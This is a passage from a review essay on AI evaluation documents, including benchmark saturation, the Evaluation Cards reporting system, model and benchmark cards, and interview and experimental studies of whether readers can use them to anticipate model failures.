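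The Remote Labor Index covers a narrower range of work than its name suggests. Its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect more useful models to score higher, but argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job from start to finish. Their organisation, Epoch AI, later tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026). Epoch's tasks and standard differ from the index's, so the two results do not conflict, but a manager who read 41.3% as the share of office work that the model could take over would be making a serious mistake.

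A test may also measure something besides the ability it is named for. If an agent designs a good logo but saves it in a corrupt file, it fails the project, but the failure is not evidence that the agent is bad at design. The client may only need to ask for the file again. Corrupt files and bad drawings lower the score equally, so she cannot tell from the score whether to try again or hire a designer.

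### When scores approach 100%

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. MATH-500, for instance, has 500 mathematics problems, so a model that scores 99.4% gets three wrong and one that scores 99.0% gets five wrong. Small changes in the test could reverse their order.

A saturated benchmark is also a poor place to look for failures. Three wrong answers are too few to reveal a pattern, and the model may still fail often at kinds of mathematics that the test leaves out. A very hard benchmark produces many failures but can make models difficult to rank. When the Remote Labor Index was new, the six agents each scored the equivalent of two to six successes, so Mazeika and colleagues added head-to-head comparisons to rank them. Even the best agent left well over 200 failures to study. The index may now be at its most useful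 for diagnosis, since Fable 5.2 has enough successes and failures to compare, provided the reader can see the results for each project.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues study benchmark saturation systematically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). Several of them also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, whose developers plan to add a live saturation index to their website. The website is the largest attempt so far to show readers what published scores leave out.

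### How Evaluation Cards traces a score

*Evaluation Cards* reviews 52 papers and extracts 730 recommendations about testing AI. It then presents a system that collects published results and displays them in a common format. By June 2026 the system contained 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The system gives each score a five-level path so readers can see what the score refers to. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH.

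| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that an apparently general claim about mathematics depends on one part of one test. Elsewhere the same paper gives GPT-5's MATH-500 score from Artificial Analysis as 98.9%, which may refer to a different split or run. It also cites a score of 84.7% from another organisation, LLM Stats. The second score implies an error rate of 15.3%, about 14 times the 1.1% implied by the first.

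Benchmark scores can help someone locate a failure only as precisely as the report breaks them down. A teacher could learn from separate scores that a model is worse at geometry than at algebra. She would need the individual questions and answers to discover that it goes wrong whenever a problem includes a diagram.

Each score also comes with four "signals", which are automatic checks on the information around it. The reproducibility signal flags missing settings that another tester would need to repeat the test. Reporting completeness is the share of 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose and known limitations, that are filled in. Provenance shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and lists risks associated with the benchmark. Comparability flags large differences between scores for the same model across settings or organisations.

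### What is missing from published results

The researchers applied these signals to the whole collection.

| What they checked | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric | 50,461 | 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting |
| Benchmarks | 635 | The median was 10.7% complete |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% had results from only one party |
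| Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model and metric | 181 | 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the 5% threshold |

For most tests, the basic settings are the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Reports on agent tests should also describe the plan and limits the agent worked under, but none did. These omissions make failures harder to diagnose. Suppose an accountant's model often stops halfway through its answers, although it did well on an accounting benchmark. If the benchmark allowed much longer answers, she may only have to change a setting; otherwise, she has probably found a real weakness. She can't tell which if the report leaves out the limit.

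Developers and independent testers had both reported on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The median of 10.7% equals 3 of the 28 fields. Much of the benchmark information comes from another program, which had produced matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a record were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median benchmark has no record, so its low score may partly reflect what the program had not yet processed. Some benchmark creators may have explained their purpose and limitations clearly in a paper that the system had not processed.

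The disagreement rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Scores differed by more than the threshold in about half of the 181 groups, but in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party. The 181 groups are the cases where the researchers could compare several organisations' scores on the same metric. They are a tiny and perhaps unusual part of the collection, so the result does not imply that half of all published scores are unreliable.

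Some of the disagreements are large. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under one name. The researchers acknowledge that their system can confuse benchmarks that have ambiguous names, which would make disagreement look more common than it is.

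The threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance variation. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds 5%. On a test with 10,000 questions, a difference of three percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, yet the system would not flag it. It also would not flag scores of 99% and 95%, although the second means five times as many errors. For someone interested in failures, comparing error rates would be more informative near the top of the scale.

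The collection also covers only language models, over-represents English-language benchmarks and very large models, and depends on what volunteers contribute or programs can gather. It may lack settings that developers have published elsewhere, such as in system cards. The study is therefore better evidence that readers can find little in one place than that developers have disclosed little overall.

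### Two views for different readers

Evaluation Cards displays the same information in two ways. The research view lists missing settings and the details of the scoring method. The summary view, which appears by default, is meant for regulators and other readers without technical training. It replaces an entry such as a missing temperature setting with a note that the report does not document how the model was prompted. Each benchmark also has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

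The researchers drew on 12 interviews, held between February and April 2026, to develop these views. They used their own contacts to recruit participants from nine organisations in North America, Europe and Asia. Five participants worked in policy, three of whom also had technical roles, and the other seven were technical specialists. All the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a score, and all wanted clear conclusions because policy staff have little time to work through technical details. Nearly all the technical evaluators worried about whether they could repeat a test.

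These needs shaped what the system does well. The researchers summarise them as one question, whether a reader has enough information to trust a result "as a basis for a decision". The four signals can help a reader decide whether to believe a score. But a score can be complete, repeatable and independently confirmed without revealing where the model fails. If three organisations had found that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects and had published every setting, the owner of the tree-care company would still not know how well the model handles animation.

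The interviews also provide little evidence of how ordinary users would cope. All the participants had a professional interest in AI, although the summary view is partly for non-technical readers. Its wording might confuse the public in ways that a policy specialist would not notice.

### Other formats and whether they help readers

Other proposals organise the evidence around a single model or benchmark. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, reviews 68 papers and proposes a short card for each model. The card lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages covered, and the capability and safety scores, with the metric and prompting method for each score. It also has space for risk assessments by outsiders. Unlike the original model cards, it requires developers to link each claimed ability to a specific test.

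The sample card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a small language model, gives a score of 85.1 on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and 32.5 on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. A parent could predict from these scores that the model would often fail to help with difficult mathematics. The card also states that the tests used only English, so the shop owner with Dutch reviews would know that the model's performance in Dutch was untested.

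The sample card for another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is less helpful. It lists Dutch and Welsh among 63 languages but gives no separate score for either. It contains no safety results and omits the metric for six of its eleven capability tests.

*BenchmarkCards*, by Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2025), presents a card that describes a benchmark instead of a model, including what the test measures and how to interpret the results. The manager could learn from such a card that the Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork, which might stop her from reading too much into the 41.3% figure. She could not learn how any particular model fails because, as Dhar and colleagues point out, the card contains no overview of a model's results. A program called Auto-BenchmarkCards now uses a language model to write these cards from published papers and data. It checks the text for factual accuracy but not for completeness,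 so a card may leave out the most important limitation without anyone noticing.

Ideally, a reader would know what a benchmark measures, how someone ran it, and how the model did on each part. Evaluation Cards combines the first two with whatever breakdown of the results is available, making it the most ambitious of these formats in that respect.

Neither Evaluation Cards nor EvalCards reports a test of whether it helps readers find failures faster or more accurately. The support for Evaluation Cards comes from interview comments. One participant thought it better than other ways of reviewing results and another called the time it saved "huge", but nobody measured the time or checked their conclusions. Its researchers plan further usability studies, and Dhar and colleagues recommend that future designers run such studies with the intended readers.

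## Interviews with people who read the documents

Several research teams have interviewed the intended users of model cards and benchmark scores, often while the users had a document in front of them. Interviews are a good way to learn what readers need, what confuses them and what they distrust. But none of the studies below compared readers' expectations with a model's actual errors, so they don't show whether a reader would identify a real failure. One study did check whether readers could tell what the model was for.

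### What analysts understood from a model card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, who thought aloud as they looked at a standard model card and a mock-up of an interactive one. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand a standard card or know what to do with it. Experts could misread results too. One thought the model did well on a group of texts, then noticed how few texts the group contained.

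The researchers then recruited 20 non-expert analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Half of them wrote code at least weekly, and half rarely or never did. In hour-long sessions, the analysts explored the card for a version of the language model DistilBERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative. A company might use it on customer reviews.

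Eight of the 20 interviewees could not correctly describe what the model did. Four realised that it classified text but not that the classes were positive and negative. Two thought the general version of DistilBERT also classified text this way. One mistook the training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of the other 12 described the model correctly but weren't confident about it. Someone who doesn't know that a model classifies sentences as positive or negative is unlikely to predict that it will misclassify sarcasm.

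This card may have been harder than most because the information was spread over two pages, one for the general model and one for the adapted version. But the study lists 11 of the "non-experts" as advanced or expert in machine learning or data science, and their job titles included data scientist and machine learning researcher. People without that background, such as shop owners, would probably struggle more.

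The warnings were also hard to interpret. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone would know which uses were unintended. Another took "bias" to mean a technical problem with how a model fits its data rather than discrimination. A technically minded reader could therefore misunderstand a developer's honest warning about bias.

### What an interactive card added

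After the standard card, the researchers demonstrated an interactive card for the same model and let the analysts explore it. One part of the page summarised the model in simpler language and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. The other part had charts of the model's performance, both overall and on sentences containing terms related to race, gender and other protected characteristics. A warning appeared when a group was too small for its results to be reliable.

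Analysts could also define their own groups within the model's data, type in new sentences, or upload a dataset. When they typed in a sentence, they saw the model's prediction and could dispute it, and the charts changed accordingly.

Suppose a hotel manager types "The room was not bad at all" and the model labels it negative. She has noticed a failure. If the model also mislabels "no complaints" and "not expensive", she has begun to locate a failure mode involving negative words. She wouldn't know how often her guests write this way, but she could find out from a sample of her reviews.

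Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information. Some of the benefits came from plainer language, a better layout and warnings, which a developer could also add to an ordinary card. Interaction added a quick way to try out examples, which would otherwise have required installing the model and writing code.

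However, the way the cards were compared favoured the new one. Everyone saw it second, when they already knew something about the model, and its designers had just shown them how to use it. The analysts may also have preferred it out of politeness. Their preferences justify testing such a card properly, and later experiments have measured the effects of redesigned documents.

Crisan and colleagues argue that interaction can encourage "productive skepticism", which means being neither too dismissive of a model nor too trusting. One analyst liked being able to see whether the model worked instead of taking the developer's word for it. This is plausible because a manager who has watched the model misread "not bad" has a reason to check its other work. But trying a few examples could also make her overconfident. A model that gets 10% of sentences wrong will still get five randomly chosen sentences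 all right 59% of the time. The study recorded what analysts said about trust but did not measure whether they trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

### How designers looked for a model's limits

People may read more carefully when they have to use what they learn. In *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues asked 23 user-experience practitioners, most of them designers at one large technology company, to plan a product feature around an unfamiliar model. In the scenario, people on a site like Twitter were sharing articles they had not understood. The participants had up to 25 minutes to address this problem with a model that summarises an article by picking out three of its sentences.

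Participants received documentation on the model's uses and limitations, and 20 sample articles with the model's summaries. After participants had sketched a design, the researchers gave them a list of possible harms to consider. The table shows what participants most wanted to know about the model's limits.

| Question | Why it mattered | How participants tried to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which articles does the model summarise badly? | They could turn the feature off for those articles or add a warning | By comparing samples of different types and lengths |
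| What would a bad summary do to users? | They could reject risky designs | By imagining how users would react to the samples |
| Why does it choose certain sentences? | They could predict how it would treat other articles | By guessing from the samples or asking for an explanation |
| How reliable is a particular summary? | They could block doubtful ones | By looking for a confidence score |

The documentation only partly answered these questions. It listed some factors that could make summaries worse, such as a poorly structured article, but participants kept thinking of others. One asked what length of article suited the model and whether it worked better on factual pieces. Based on the sample summaries, this participant eventually decided to exclude opinion pieces, but admitted to not understanding the model well.

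Checking 20 articles may have been a sensible precaution, but that is too few to establish where a model fails. If it fails on 5% of articles, there is a 36% chance that 20 random ones will include no failures. Some participants asked for subgroup results, which would have been a much better guide.

Unlike the analysts in the model card study, these participants had little trouble understanding what they read. Most were experienced in designing AI products, and the documentation left out the more technical parts of a model card. They had more difficulty working out what the documentation meant for their own users. After reading that the model does worse on some kinds of article, one participant worried that the feature would favour clickbait, because simple articles might get the best summaries. The model's developer could hardly have warned of this without knowing about the planned feature.

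Only five of the 23 participants said they understood the model well, and three of those five were among the six with the least experience of AI design. Five of these six had also skipped the step of looking at several sample summaries, compared with two of the 17 others. The difference in confidence depends on very few people, and chance alone would produce one this large about 9% of the time. Still, it is a reason to be careful about asking readers whether a document helped them, because people who don't know what to look for may be satisfied sooner.

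### Why benchmark scores seldom settle a decision

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All of them had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. The interviewees included engineers, professors, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, and bad scores tended to influence them more than good ones. A very low score could end a project, but a high score did not guarantee a release. One participant described how a drop in a score had led his colleagues to discover a mistake they had made in developing a model. Benchmarks can therefore help people notice a failure. But his colleagues could also inspect the model and undo the mistake, while a customer who saw the same drop would know only that something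 had got worse.

Academic researchers often needed only a higher score, which showed that a new method was better than the old one and helped them publish it. Product and policy staff had to decide whether a model was good enough to use, which comparing models doesn't show. One participant imagined several models scoring between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. A law firm would not know whether to start using them or wait for 95%. If human lawyers scored 60% on the same test, the models might already be doing very well.

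Benchmark tasks were also often unlike the work people had in mind. A medical AI researcher said multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models did in the clinic. A software developer who had read through the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, thought many were irrelevant or wrong. Someone who tested safety features could not rely on public benchmarks because his company had its own policy on what the model should refuse. He also avoided reporting a single score, since one measure often improved while another got worse.

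Speech recognition was an exception. Its standard measure, the word error rate, is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, which is close to what users care about.

Many participants made up for these weaknesses by building their own benchmarks, sometimes with help from experts in the field, or checking outputs by hand. Hardy and colleagues conclude that even ideal benchmarks would not remove the need for human evaluation. A technology company can afford this work more easily than a small business can.

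The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. In interviews for *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Dutch government staff admitted that raw scores would make them more likely to choose the top model, even if another worked just as well in practice and fitted their values better. Even the technical staff were unfamiliar with benchmarks such as MMLU and struggled to interpret the numbers. A ranking may therefore have the most influence on readers who struggle to evaluate it.

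### What lawyers and campaigners distrust

Some outsiders read these documents to hold companies to account, not to choose a model. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 13 people from civil society organisations and six from law and regulation, mostly in the United States. Participants first imagined a "magic paper" that could answer any question about an AI system. They then thought aloud while reading a real document of their choice, such as a Google model card, a Meta system card or one of Microsoft's "Transparency Notes", and discussed how to make companies more accountable. Participants considered such documents valuable but saw four barriers to using them to protect the public.

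One barrier was that participants found the content better suited to technology companies than to the communities an AI system might harm. A participant who read Meta's card for the Instagram feed wanted it to list every rule for choosing posts, and suspected that the company had picked its most harmless ones as examples. Another objected that model cards concentrate on accuracy, when "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Some of the harms that campaigners worry about occur when a system works as intended, so even a perfect account of its failures would leave them out.

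Participants thought companies showcase their most presentable models. A lawyer feared that outsiders would spend their time on these and overlook the problematic ones. Others thought, like Wan and colleagues, that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from describing harms. Several participants wanted to see documents for unfinished systems, while their objections could still lead to changes.

They also worried that policymakers rely too much on transparency. It is easy for everyone to support, but publishing a problem does not oblige anybody to fix it. One lawyer read the limitations of a Microsoft sentiment detection product and doubted that disclosing such serious problems was enough to justify selling it. The lawyer could identify the problems from the document but had no way to act on them.

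The remaining barrier was that documents can shift responsibility to users. A Transparency Note opens by referring to "the choices system owners can make", where "system owners" are the customers who deploy the system. One participant took this to mean that customers would be responsible for the consequences, and would have preferred Microsoft to explain its own choices. In the housing office, a clerk who missed a wrong amount of money could be blamed because the developer had warned that the tool struggled with some accents.

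Participants worried that these barriers would shift power towards companies. A company decides which systems outsiders can examine, and it can point to its voluntary documents when it argues against stricter laws. Campaigners and users have to look for the harms and deal with them. The interviews are good evidence that these readers distrust the documents, but not of why companies write them as they do. Kawakami and colleagues carried out the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part for that reason, so critics of the industry may be underrepresented.

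### What buyers want and sellers disclose

In a more recent study, *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten public-sector staff as well as nine people from companies that sell AI to US local governments. They discussed the AI FactSheet, a 23-question form that a coalition of state and local governments asks sellers to complete. They also examined 39 completed forms.

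Many buyers wanted the form to help them judge whether a product was good enough and safe enough for their purposes. Sellers often saw it as an advertisement, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. They were reluctant to describe their methods in documents that competitors could obtain. This fits the campaigners' suspicion that companies hold back information to protect themselves, but some sellers didn't know the answers because they had built their products on another company's model.

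Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Another seller reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city could not tell from this figure whether the test questions resembled those its residents ask.

Both buyers and sellers found the form useful mainly for starting a conversation. One seller answered a question about conditions in which a product works badly by saying that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That answer is useless by itself, but a housing manager could respond by describing her callers and asking for results on similar recordings. She would have to know that accents and phone lines can affect the results, and both sides acknowledged that public agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical details. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies not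 to base a technical assessment on the form, and to combine it with trials and independent audits.

### What is known about ordinary users

Almost everyone in these studies had a professional interest in AI, as did the people interviewed for *Evaluation Cards*. Recruiting online does not necessarily reach many non-experts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about how they try out models, and only about three of them (6%) were non-technical.

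The best recent evidence on ordinary users comes from *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy, in several parts of the world.

| | Users | Builders | Policy staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
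| Said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

Fewer than 29% of users have read a system card if some of that 29% had only heard of one. The survey probably also overstates how well the general public knows these documents, because its users had to use generative AI in their main role and most came from a paid research platform. Users who knew of system cards rated them 69 out of 100 for usefulness on average, compared with 80 among builders. Of all 400 respondents, 97 could not say whether public documentation existed for an AI tool they used.

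The users cared about the limits of AI when the stakes were high. The researchers asked them to choose the three kinds of information they would find most useful in different situations. In an everyday scenario, 12% chose a statement of what the system should and should not be used for, compared with 44% when the question concerned their health. Even more chose sources (74%) and an explanation of the answer (66%), while only 9% chose evaluation results.

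These preferences suggest that users mainly want help with the answer in front of them. A source can help someone notice that a particular claim about a medicine is wrong, whereas a benchmark score can at best help them predict how often such mistakes will happen. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), young people interviewed about mental health chatbots similarly wanted to trace how a chatbot had reached its conclusions so that they could judge the accuracy themselves.

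Smith and colleagues also held a focus group in which 20 users read three stories about AI producing misleading results. They voted on the features they would have liked, such as sources and confidence scores, but the exercise did not test whether those features would have helped them spot the errors. Someone who asks for sources may never open them, and a confidence score would help only if it were lower when the AI was wrong.

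## Experiments on making documents easier to understand

Interviews can reveal what confuses readers, and experiments can test whether a different document would confuse them less. Researchers have given people different versions of a table, card, report or label, then measured their understanding, arguments, concerns or trust. Only some of these outcomes are relevant to diagnosing AI failures. Someone who reads an error table correctly has a basis for predicting failures, but someone who trusts a device more after reading its label may have learned nothing about when it fails.

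### Reading a table of right and wrong predictions

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a program's predictions with what turned out to be true. Suppose the housing office uses 100 past calls to test a program that labels calls as urgent or not urgent.

| | Program labelled it urgent | Program labelled it not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent call | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
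| Other call | 10 (false positives) | 70 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The program is right about 85 of the 100 calls. It misses 5 of the 20 urgent ones, or 25%, and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 others, or 12.5%. A clerk who answers the flagged calls first will find that 10 of the 25 flagged calls, or 40%, are not urgent. This figure is the false discovery rate, the term used in the smile detector's model card. The 12.5% and the 40% are both based on the same ten mistakes, so a reader who divides by the wrong total will badly misjudge how often to expect a false alarm.

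In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first asked 102 people online to read a standard confusion matrix. Of these, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive", and 54% were confused about which direction to read the table.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 483 people who had never come across a confusion matrix. The figures came from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and covered two groups of defendants. Each person saw one of five designs: the standard table, the same table with plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended", or the plain labels in a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart. Participants answered 11 questions and earned a bonus for correct answers.

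| Type of question | Standard table | Plain labels | Flow chart with plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a number (4 questions) | 69% correct | 90% | 92% |
| Comparing groups or working out a percentage (4) | 66% | 72% | 79% |
| Predicting what happens to a new defendant (3) | 42% | 58% | 69% |
| All 11 questions | 60% | 74% | 81% |

Plain labels raised the average number of correct answers from 6.65 to 8.18, and the flow chart, which traces defendants from the prediction to the outcome, added another 0.73. The tree diagram made no significant difference beyond the labels. The bar chart helped only with the questions about new defendants.

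Answering those questions comes closest to predicting a failure. One asked how likely the program was to label a defendant high risk if he would not re-offend. Even with the flow chart and the figures in front of them, people got almost a third of these questions wrong. A judge doesn't know in advance who will re-offend, so she would also need the share of people labelled high risk who do not re-offend, which is the equivalent of the 40% in the housing office. The experiment asked about this too, but in the second group of questions, where plain labels alone brought no significant improvement.

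People were poor judges of which design helped them. On a seven-point scale, plain labels raised the rating for ease of understanding from 2.9 to 5.1. The flow chart produced more correct answers than the relabelled table, but people did not find it easier to understand. A developer who chose a format by asking readers which was clearer would probably have missed the flow chart's benefit.

Plain labels take little effort to write, and any developer who knows what a program is for can write "calls wrongly marked urgent" instead of "false positives". The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what it will be used for, so the company that builds a product on the model would have to write the labels. Since participants saw separate figures for two groups, the experiment is also good evidence that many lay people can use subgroup results if the wording is plain. It doesn't show whether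 they would find those results in a longer document.

### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a card that covers a whole system. The card gives the system's purpose, benefits and risks, the steps taken against each risk, the data it uses, its models' overall performance, and contact details for complaints. The researchers compared the card with a longer impact assessment report with the same content.

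The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each wrote two emails, one based on a card and one based on a report. The emails were about two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to its operators, either thanking them or asking them to remove it.

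| | Developers | Compliance experts | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report (out of 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Average time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Average time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card helped every group, and members of the public who used it wrote better emails than professionals who used the report. The card also saved an average of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

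Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave the same grade 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. To earn full marks, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and include varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and ways to reduce the risks. These four topics nearly match the card's headings, so a participant with the card could do well by taking a point from each section, while one with the report had to find the same points in a longer text.

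The grades are therefore good evidence that people found and used information more easily with the card, but not that they could find a failure. Either recommendation could earn full marks, and the systems did not exist, so there were no real errors to compare with the emails. If the checkout had regularly charged the wrong customer and neither document had mentioned it, a well-argued email in favour of the checkout would still have scored five. At most, the experiment provides evidence about how well people predict problems that a document already lists.

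Some participants worried about what the card left out. One developer thought that "there may be something missing in the big picture". A 2023 experiment by Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues suggests that such doubts can affect how people see the AI. Bogucka and colleagues report that non-experts in that experiment considered a long model card harder to understand than a short one, but that the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

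That loss of trust is a problem if the AI works well, because a short card may put off people who would benefit from using the AI. If it works badly, their doubts are useful. Ratings of trustworthiness don't show which is the case, but they do suggest a risk that developers could make a poor model look more trustworthy by writing more about it.

Shortening a card can also remove the details readers need to predict a failure. A shop owner who wants to count customers could do without most of the technical information about PeopleNet, the Nvidia model that finds people in pictures. But she needs the warning that it may miss people who are mostly hidden behind others, and an editor who didn't know her doorway was crowded might cut that warning. The impact assessment card links to the full report to avoid this trade-off, but the link helps only if the reader suspects that the report contains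 something relevant. Bogucka and colleagues do not consider the card a replacement for detailed reports.

### Whether documents draw attention to problems

A document might also help by making readers think about a problem they would otherwise overlook. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with or were learning machine learning. Boyd asked them to plan a system for a jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces in its shops and then identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

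Everyone received 171 photos to train the system with. Boyd had deliberately chosen mostly white and male faces. About 89% of the photos showed people who appeared white, and 71% showed men. Eleven randomly selected participants also received a datasheet. It disclosed that the photos came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented to this use. It did not mention other problems with the plan, such as the privacy of the chain's customers. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes, then answered questions that gradually led up to ethics.

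Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least some of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical concern while working, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. In a study this small, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

The datasheet may have reminded people of what they already knew. During the interview, every participant without a datasheet named at least one concern, and Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethical issues could help a lot. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups may already have been thinking about race and policing.

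The flaw most relevant to diagnosis was the choice of photos, because a system trained on them would probably make more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. In Boyd's breakdown by issue, five people with the datasheet and four without it mentioned biased training data as they worked, so the groups barely differed. The difference may have been small because anyone could see the imbalance by looking at the photos. However, one participant without a datasheet brought up bias in face recognition almost immediately, then opened the photos and judged them "almost uniformly distributed".

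Recognising the imbalance helps with predicting a failure and suggests a possible cause, but it did not lead to an obvious remedy. Participants who wanted to change the mix of photos disagreed about whether it should match the chain's customers, match the US population or include equal numbers from each group. One considered darkening the skin in existing photos before realising that facial features differ too. Boyd reports that participants made few decisions during the task and often changed their minds. This fits Winecoff and Bogen's reading that both groups struggled to plan, although 25 minutes is not long to plan a project. The datasheet may have made it easier to consider replacing the photos entirely, since all four people who suggested this had read one.

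A document could be easier to act on if it listed remedies next to the risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built RiskRAG, a program that drafts such a report for a given model. It searches 2,672 distinct risk sections from Hugging Face model cards and 649 reports of real incidents, then draws on the relevant passages to describe the risks of particular uses and ways to reduce them.

The team tested these reports in two studies. In the first, 50 developers had to argue for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the new report to an ordinary model card. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for work in the media industry. They gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously with the new reports.

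The second study is closer to a real decision than the email experiment, because participants had to choose one model over another. But a cautious, well-argued choice can still be wrong. If one model's report lists more risks because people have written more about similar models, a careful reader might reject it in favour of a model that fails more often. The reports can help people predict failures by suggesting what to test, but someone still has to run the tests. Several researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, worked on both this program and the impact assessment card, and both projects judged a document partly by the arguments people wrote. It would be useful for another team to check whether the benefits hold with a different task.

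### What patients look for on a label

Some designers have proposed AI labels, modelled on food nutrition labels, that a patient could read before deciding whether to use a medical device. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested such labels in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, an experiment from January 2026. The labels were for a fictional smartwatch and phone app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots.

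The researchers showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels and asked which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that patients would choose a device.

| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
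| Mentions that a clinician checks the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Shares data only if the patient opts in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Mentions an endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Patients did respond to accuracy, which the labels gave separately for people with and without the condition. A confusion matrix makes the same distinction, which could help a patient predict whether the device is more likely to miss an episode or raise a false alarm. The experiment did not ask patients to make that prediction.

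External validation, which usually means testing a device on patients from outside the group used to develop it, had little effect. Yet it is one of the more useful facts for someone wondering whether a device will work for her, since a device may perform worse outside the setting where it was developed. Patients may not have understood the term or seen why it mattered. The figures for external validation and regulatory approval are not strictly comparable, however, because some labels left out regulatory approval, whereas every label described some form of validation. External validation might have had a larger effect if it had been compared with no mention of validation.

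Patients can sensibly rely on regulatory approval, because a regulator may have seen evidence that patients couldn't evaluate themselves. But they can't learn from the approval whose heart rhythms the device tends to misread. They are trusting the regulator instead of diagnosing the device's failures, and that trust is only as reliable as the regulator's checks.

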